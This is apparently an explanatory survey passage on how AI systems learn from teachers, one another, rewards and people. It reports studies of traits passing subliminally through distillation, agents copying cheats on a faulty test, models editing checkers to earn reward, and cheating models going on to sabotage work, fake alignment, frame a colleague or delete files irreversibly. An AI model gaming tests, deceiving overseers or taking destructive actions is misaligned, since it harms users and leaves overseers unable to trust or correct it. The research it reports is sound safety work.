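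However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect in a small model even when they trained all its parameters, and found that it could pass between different models, though much more weakly. When teacher and student were the same model from the Pythia family, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the control group, typically by about 35 percentage points. When the two models had different designs, this happened in 14% of cases, typically by 2.5 points.

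Tang and colleagues then replaced the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn at random at the same overall frequencies. In the Pythia models, 40–92% of the effect remained, so a large part of the signal lay in those frequencies. In another model family, only 5–36% remained.

Harmful behaviour can spread in the same way. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models to give bad advice, then used them to train student models on harmless questions. They removed harmful answers from the material that the teachers wrote. The table shows how often students with 8 billion parameters then gave coherent but harmful answers. The original model gave such answers 6.7% of the time and the teachers 83.3%.

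| Training method | Trained on varied harmless questions | Trained on mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Distillation on the teacher's answers, using all its token probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |

On-policy distillation trains a student model on its own answers, but this did not protect the student from a bad teacher. In a test with a larger model, removing the student's harmful answers before each update did not help either.

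An agent can inherit dangerous habits too. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher model to prefer deleting files and accounts. They then had it perform tasks that didn't call for deletion, and discarded every example that mentioned deletion or anything similar. Student models trained on the remaining examples were given new tasks that offered deletion as one of several options. They chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model, though their rate varied from 8.8% to 59.8% between training runs. In a simulation where agents could investigate before acting, 33.9% of the students' attempts ended with something irreversibly destroyed, compared with 6.4% for the original model.

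Paraphrasing the training data does not reliably stop a student model from picking up unwanted traits. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that a preference for dolphins spread through faithful paraphrases about as strongly when the text contradicted the preference (18.1 points) as when it was unrelated (19.1 points). *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that paraphrasing often failed, and that freezing some of the student's layers helped only partly and made the student learn the intended task less well. A modified training procedure, liminal training, worked better, reducing the unwanted trait while preserving much of what the student was supposed to learn.

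Changing the teacher had the largest effect. When Askin and colleagues trained misaligned students with a well-behaved teacher, all three methods brought harmful answers back to near the original model's level.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up bad conduct from one another without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. Vaid told the agents not to write code just to pass a test, and to report any task they could not complete as specified.

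In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, usually labelled accepted or rejected. The table combines results from several experiments with one model.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat labelled as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
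| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The filtering effect that made copying successful in the computer tournament did harm here, because the faulty test rejected every correct solution and accepted only cheats. Agents also seem to have taken the label as permission to cheat. Of 68 single agents that saw no cheat but read that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 cheated.

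Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One agent in each network always cheated. Among the others, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without. Cheating neighbours were not randomly assigned, so this is weaker evidence of causation than the experiments that changed only the record.

Warnings helped if they came early enough. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating after three more rounds, compared with 30% when they stayed silent. In small teams, 20% of agents were still cheating after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% were if the record showed it as accepted.

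The habit weakened when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. After a handover, the figures were 39% and 32%. About 80% of the agents used a single OpenAI model, but behavior differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted.

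### Earning the reward without doing the task

The agents in these experiments learned to cheat by copying, but a machine can also discover cheating by trial and error. In reward hacking, a machine earns reward without doing the intended task by exploiting a flaw in how its designer measures success.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a test in which both are easy to measure. A model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, and a program checks the answer. The model can edit both the puzzle and the checking program, so it can pass without solving anything. An attempt counts as reward hacking if

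measured reward = 1 and true reward = 0.

Of eight models trained only on the measured reward, two learned to cheat and the other six improved at the puzzle.

The researchers then trained those six models on solutions from a stronger model before repeating the reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the check, so about 190 of the 15,599 examples (1.2%) were cheats. The models hardly cheated at first, but several learned to during reinforcement learning, and one ended up cheating in 96% of its attempts.

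GRPO's scoring rule helps explain why such a small number of examples can matter. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a puzzle it cannot solve. If all eight are honest, they all fail and have no effect on training. If one is a successful cheat, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and each honest attempt gets −0.38, so cheating becomes more likely. A model that cheats 1% of the time has about an 8% chance of producing at least one cheat in a group of eight.

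Cheating also spread to other programming tasks. On a standard set of problems, the share of passing solutions that relied on cheating rose from 3–4% to about 40% in two of the models.

| Remedy tested on the model that cheated most | Effect on cheating | Effect on honest performance |
|---|---|---|
| Removing cheats from the examples | Near zero throughout | Solved about 78% of puzzles, the best result |
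| Penalising detected cheats | Below 20% | Recovered and kept improving |
| Forbidding changes to the tests | Below 20% | Fell to about 40%, or to zero with stricter wording |
| Permitting cheating during training only | Below 20% | Fell at first, then partly recovered |

The first remedy requires an exact check of every example, but only once. Penalties require a way to detect cheats throughout training, which was simple here because any cheat involved changing a file.

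### From cheating to wider misconduct

Reward hacking is more worrying because a model that learns to cheat on programming tests may also behave badly elsewhere. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on models that they had given information about possible cheats and then trained in programming environments that Anthropic used in production. According to the summary in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, models that learned to cheat also cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged work and pretended to be better aligned than they were.

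The same summary lists three remedies that worked: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions present cheating as acceptable. A model that cheats against instructions may learn that it is the kind of system that misbehaves, but it has less reason to learn this if cheating is allowed.

Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed outcomes. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes an attempt at the UK AI Security Institute using openly available models. The models reliably learned to cheat, but wider misconduct was inconsistent. In one test, a model could gain influence by framing a human colleague. The model with the most misconduct framed the colleague in 71% of attempts, but its average rate of misconduct across all tests was only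 about 15%. The benefit of inoculation prompting was unclear.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, did reproduce both the wider misconduct and the remedy. With inoculation prompting, models that cheated scored about as well on misconduct tests as models that had never learned to cheat. The researchers also first trained a model on 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. The model then expressed this view even when challenged, but after learning to cheat it behaved worse than models without this training. Its stated beliefs thus poorly predicted how later training would affect it.

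The strongest evidence against a general link between cheating and wider misconduct comes from *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*. Joey Yudelson and Vladimir Ivanov trained two large models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a wide range of programming tasks without telling them about the cheats. Both learned to cheat, sometimes on unfamiliar tasks too, but showed almost no wider misconduct. The varied tasks may have taught them many separate tricks instead of a general disposition. Another possibility is that other studies found wider misconduct because their documents or hints had already linked cheating with bad character.

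### Is imitation safer?

The same two models did become broadly misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov trained them to imitate bad examples, following an earlier experiment with insecure code. For these models, copying bad conduct did more harm than learning to cheat by trial and error. The examples and the cheats taught different things, so the comparison is not exact, but it is evidence against assuming that imitation is safe in itself.

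Trial and error also did less harm when the reward was sound. When Jose and Stastny trained models on the same programming problems but removed the opportunities to cheat, the models' misconduct did not rise as it did in those that cheated. The harm therefore came from the flawed reward rather than from trial and error itself. But designers cannot always fix the reward so easily, because many tasks have no exact test of success.

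Learning the reward from people does not avoid the problems of imitation. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which programs inferred a reward from human preferences. The programs mistook accompanying cues for causes, even with many comparisons to learn from. A robot that then learns by trial and error to maximise such a reward may pursue the wrong cue more effectively than an imitator would.

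Imitation is limited by how the demonstrators behave and what they know, while trial and error is limited by the quality of the reward. Imitation is safer when the demonstrators are trustworthy and the reward is easy to exploit, because a pure imitator gains nothing from finding a new exploit. Trial and error can be safer when the test of success is reliable and the demonstrators may not be, because practice can correct mistakes that an imitator would copy.

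## What happens when people and AI systems learn from each other?

People now learn from language models, which are themselves trained on what people have written. In *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, Katherine Collins, Umang Bhatt and Ilia Sucholutsky add this loop to Rogers' model and ask whether a population becomes better informed when its members can easily get advice from an AI system.

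### An AI system in Rogers' model

The simulated world has 1,000 agents and one right behaviour, which has a 1% chance of changing at each step. An agent that experiments finds the right behaviour 66% of the time, and a 5% penalty for experimenting reduces this to 62.7%. Agents with the right behaviour survive each step with probability 0.93, and the others with probability 0.85. New agents replace those that die and usually inherit a survivor's way of learning. By the paper's formula, a population in which everyone experiments has a long-run average of about 0.58 (0.627 × 0.93), out of a maximum of 0.93.

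Agents can consult the AI system without penalty. The system matches the population's average behaviour after every step, so if 58% of agents have the right behaviour, its advice is right 58% of the time. Adding this system doesn't change the long-run average, which stays at 0.58 even if copying other people carries a larger penalty or becomes less reliable than asking the AI. This is because, as in Rogers' original model, more and more agents give up experimenting until the advice is no better than an experiment.

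Collins and colleagues then made the AI unavailable whenever agents could expect to do better by experimenting. Agents relied on it much less, but the average did not change, since the rule keeps agents away from a bad source without improving it.

Checking the advice did raise the average. Agents asked the AI first and experimented only if its answer failed, so their chance of success was

1 − (1 − chance that the AI is right) × (1 − 0.627).

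If the AI is right 58% of the time, 84% of these agents succeed. The AI's accuracy then rises to match their average, which helps the next round of agents. In the long run, the formula gives an average of about 0.89. If the right behaviour had a 50% chance of changing at each step, and each change made the AI's knowledge useless, the average would be about 0.7. These agents, like the critical learners in earlier models, can tell whether an answer has failed without any penalty for checking.

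An AI system that rarely updated did harm, especially in a fast-changing world. If a system updates once every ten steps on average, its knowledge is current about 92% of the time when the world changes once every hundred steps on average, but only about 53% of the time when the world changes once every ten. Beyond a certain frequency, further updates made little difference, so a developer could avoid paying for them.

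The researchers also let the AI experiment for itself. When its experiments used few resources and usually succeeded, the population did much better, whether or not people checked the AI's answers. When they used few resources but often failed, the AI kept replacing people's knowledge with its own mistakes, and the population did worse unless people checked its answers.

In the last set of simulations, each use of the AI cut an agent's own ability to learn by 10%, so seven uses would reduce the success rate of its experiments from 62.7% to 30%. If the AI was the only source to copy from, the population settled at a lower level than critical learners reached without this loss. If agents could also learn from other people, at a higher cost, they came to prefer people and the average stayed high. A population that had sunk to the lower level recovered after the researchers phased the AI out.

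A model this simple shows what follows from its assumptions but not how large the effects are in practice. Collins and colleagues chose the 10% loss rather than measuring it. In their model, the right answer is the same for everybody, and there is only one AI system, whose presence never changes the world. The system also learns from everyone equally, whereas real training data contain far more from some groups than from others.

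### Learning from programs that surpass people

AI systems can now discover things that people don't already know. In 2022, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues reported that a program trained by reinforcement learning had discovered faster ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. Anyone can check these methods with ordinary algebra, so mathematicians can learn from them without having to trust the program.

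The game of Go offers a longer record of what people do with such knowledge. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. For each move, they used the superhuman program KataGo to estimate how much lower the player's chance of winning was than it would have been with the program's choice.

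The quality of play in Go changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat a world champion in 2016 and strong programs became available in 2017. Players also began to make novel moves earlier in the game. A move is novel if it is the first in a game to produce a sequence that no earlier game in the database contains. Before 2016, novel moves were about 0.6 percentage points worse than other moves, measured by the chance of winning. Afterwards, novel moves improved by 1.1 points and other moves by about 0.6, so the gap nearly closed.

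The players' improvement probably went beyond memorising the programs' moves. About 60% of human moves differed from the program's choice, and these improved too. So did moves 21 to 50, and 99% of games have left all known sequences by move 21. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's recommendations, which is when a memorised sequence stops being useful. To test whether the new ideas were only borrowed, Shin and colleagues added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the database, dated them just before the programs appeared, and found that the rise in novelty hardly changed.

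A before-and-after comparison of a whole profession cannot rule out other causes of the better play, and Shin and colleagues do not claim to have proved that novelty caused it. But the timing and the tests for memorisation suggest that players learned something general. Shin and colleagues report that other research groups have confirmed the rise in quality. Go suits this kind of learning unusually well, because the programs are far stronger than any person and professionals who study with them must still choose their own moves in a game.

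### Does AI assistance erode skill?

Doctors who use AI while they work may get less practice. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and the software marks possible growths on the screen. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without AI, 795 in the three months before the software was introduced and 648 in the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

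The estimated drop is 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5). Patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so differences between patients or seasons may explain some of the drop.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

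| Phase | Seven less experienced doctors | Six experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 31.9% | 28.3% |
| With AI | 39.5% | 26.7% |
| After its removal | 36.3% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. After it was removed, neither group differed reliably from its starting level. The less experienced doctors' apparent gain from 31.9% to 36.3% almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctor performed each examination.

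In the Polish study, doctors were still using AI in some examinations when the researchers counted what they found in the others, whereas the doctors in the Norwegian study had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade after the AI is gone. That would fit both results, but doctors at a hospital that keeps the software could still perform worse when they have to work without it.

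The Norwegian study could also have missed a loss of skill. Three of the less experienced doctors performed only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase. For this group, that phase came an average of about 17 months after the first, so ordinary practice should have made them better, and a loss of skill could have cancelled that gain.

AI may also help people learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at the independent work of six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI scored better on quality measures. Six doctors are too few to separate the effect of the training from differences in talent. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study in which detection without AI did not decline and doctors who already found many growths improved faster.

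These results do not support the rapid loss in Collins and colleagues' simulations. The Polish detection rate fell by about a fifth after three months of routine use, while in the simulations two uses of the AI cause the same loss. The simulations also suggest that people could come to depend on a source they can no longer correct. That possibility remains open, because only the study of six doctors looked at people who had used AI in their initial training.

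### Models trained on model output

If people publish what AI systems write, later systems will learn from it. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes how this makes models worse, which it calls "model collapse". A model first loses information about rare cases, and its output eventually becomes narrow and unlike the original data.

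Chance alone can erase rare facts when models train on other models' output. Suppose that one in 1,000 notes about mushrooms mentions a rare poisonous species, and a model that has learned the true frequencies writes 1,000 new notes. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the species. If none does, a second model trained only on those notes cannot learn that the species exists, and neither can any later model in the chain. Imperfect training adds further errors.

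Shumailov and colleagues trained successive generations of a small language model, each on text generated by the one before. When they used no original text after the first round, later generations became worse at predicting real text and began to produce passages that the first model would never have produced. When they also trained each generation on a random 10% of the original text, performance declined only slightly.

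Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that new data on the internet are added to old data rather than replacing them. They trained series of small language models on children's stories. Errors grew when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to all the earlier data.

To see why, suppose each model fits a straight line to noisy data produced by the one before, so every generation adds a new error. If each generation's data replace the previous data, these errors add up in full. If the data accumulate, generation i supplies 1/i of the total, so its noise shifts the line by 1/i as much and adds only 1/i² as much to the squared error. The table gives the approximate total squared error, with the first model's set to 1.

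| Training data for each generation | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 10 | 100 |
| Only the previous model's output, in growing amounts | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| All earlier data plus the new output | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The total in the last row never exceeds about 1.64. The original data therefore have to stay in the mixture, because having more data is not enough.

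Keeping old data worked less well for models that generate pictures of faces. Their errors still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) also cites a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that collapse can persist when real and generated data are mixed, and suggests that each round may need fresh real data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) lists both keeping old data and regularly adding new real data as remedies.

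This disagreement is partly about the definition of collapse, since Gerstgrasser and colleagues count only errors that grow without limit. They also assume in their test that the truth stays the same. Old data record what people knew when they wrote them, so when the world changes, someone still has to find out what is new, as in Rogers' model.

### How fast should an AI system learn from its users?

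People's beliefs also become training data, including beliefs they got from an AI system. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study people who each start with one piece of evidence and then repeatedly average their beliefs with those of their contacts. An AI system forms a weighted average of everyone's beliefs and feeds it back to them. Its output changes according to

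next output = ρ × present output + (1 − ρ) × average of current beliefs,

where a low ρ means fast updating.

Even without AI, a large group that talks mostly among itself gains too much influence. If two thirds of people belong to a majority, and contact is five times as likely within a group as between groups, the paper's equations give the majority's evidence 76% of the weight in everyone's final beliefs, rather than the 67% it should have.

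A system that gave more weight to the minority could correct this, but its designer does not know exactly how separate the groups are or how much each relies on AI. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the system updates too fast, essentially no single choice of weights improves on having no AI in every case they consider. If it updates slowly enough, some choices do. Fast updating feeds the distorted beliefs back to people before the system has drawn on a longer history.

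Collins and colleagues found that rare updates do harm, but they made different assumptions. In their simulations, the right behaviour keeps changing and people keep experimenting, so an old answer may be wrong. Here the truth never changes and no new evidence arrives after the start, so slow updating loses nothing. A real system faces both problems, so the best updating speed depends on how quickly its subject changes and how much of the new data repeats the system's own output.

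People ended up with more accurate beliefs on every topic than without AI when each topic had its own system, that system learned only from the group with first-hand evidence on the topic, and that group relied on it more than others did. Replacing these systems with a single general one made beliefs less accurate on at least one topic.

### Could shared knowledge collapse?

An AI system can also weaken shared knowledge by giving good advice. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) proposes a model in which a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. People who study their own case also add a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares, but they have no private reason to value that contribution, which creates a free-rider problem. If AI gives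 accurate advice about each case, people study less and add less to the shared knowledge.

Let X be the precision of general knowledge, e each person's effort, I the number of people who pool what they learn, and λ the amount that a unit of effort contributes. Then

1/X(next) = 1/(X + λ × I × e) + D,

where D measures how much the world changes between periods. Effort raises X, and change wears it down. People choose a higher e when general knowledge is good, because it makes knowledge of their own case more useful, and a lower e when the AI's advice is accurate.

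Whether knowledge declines or disappears depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which people cut their effort when its reward falls by 1%. When little knowledge is left, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², while the effort people choose is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. If X halves, the effort needed falls to a quarter of its previous level. With an elasticity of 2, people still put in half their previous effort, which is more than needed, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, they put in only an eighth, which is too little, so knowledge keeps declining. If the elasticity is above 4, sufficiently accurate AI makes knowledge collapse from any starting point.

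Even below that level, making the advice more accurate raises long-run welfare only up to a point, then lowers it. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider a regulator that deliberately makes the advice less accurate. If knowledge has fallen too far, the regulator withholds all advice until people have rebuilt that knowledge, then allows advice up to a fixed level of accuracy.

Among other criticisms of the model, *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) argues that this remedy is politically infeasible and that nobody has measured the elasticity on which the result depends. The second objection is more serious for the prediction of collapse. An elasticity of 4 is high, since it means that a 10% fall in the reward for studying cuts effort by about a third.

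The same critique objects to the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues partly answer this in an extension where AI adds some general knowledge of its own each period, as it can in games and formal proofs, where a program can check the results. General knowledge then never falls to zero, but more accurate advice about particular cases still lowers it. In another extension, AI also helps people pool what they know, and the warning holds only if this benefit grows slowly enough as the advice improves.

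The evidence so far is more about how much people share than how much they know. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25% decline in public contributions to Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Acemoglu and colleagues point to a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and write less on subjects that ChatGPT covers well. Programmers who get the same answer from a chatbot have not lost any knowledge, and many of the missing questions may have been repeats. But a solution that someone works out in a private conversation doesn't reach the next person with the same problem unless the user or the AI company publishes it, or it is used in training. In the model, better ways of pooling what people have found out and checked raise welfare however accurate the AI is, and the model's critic also favours them.
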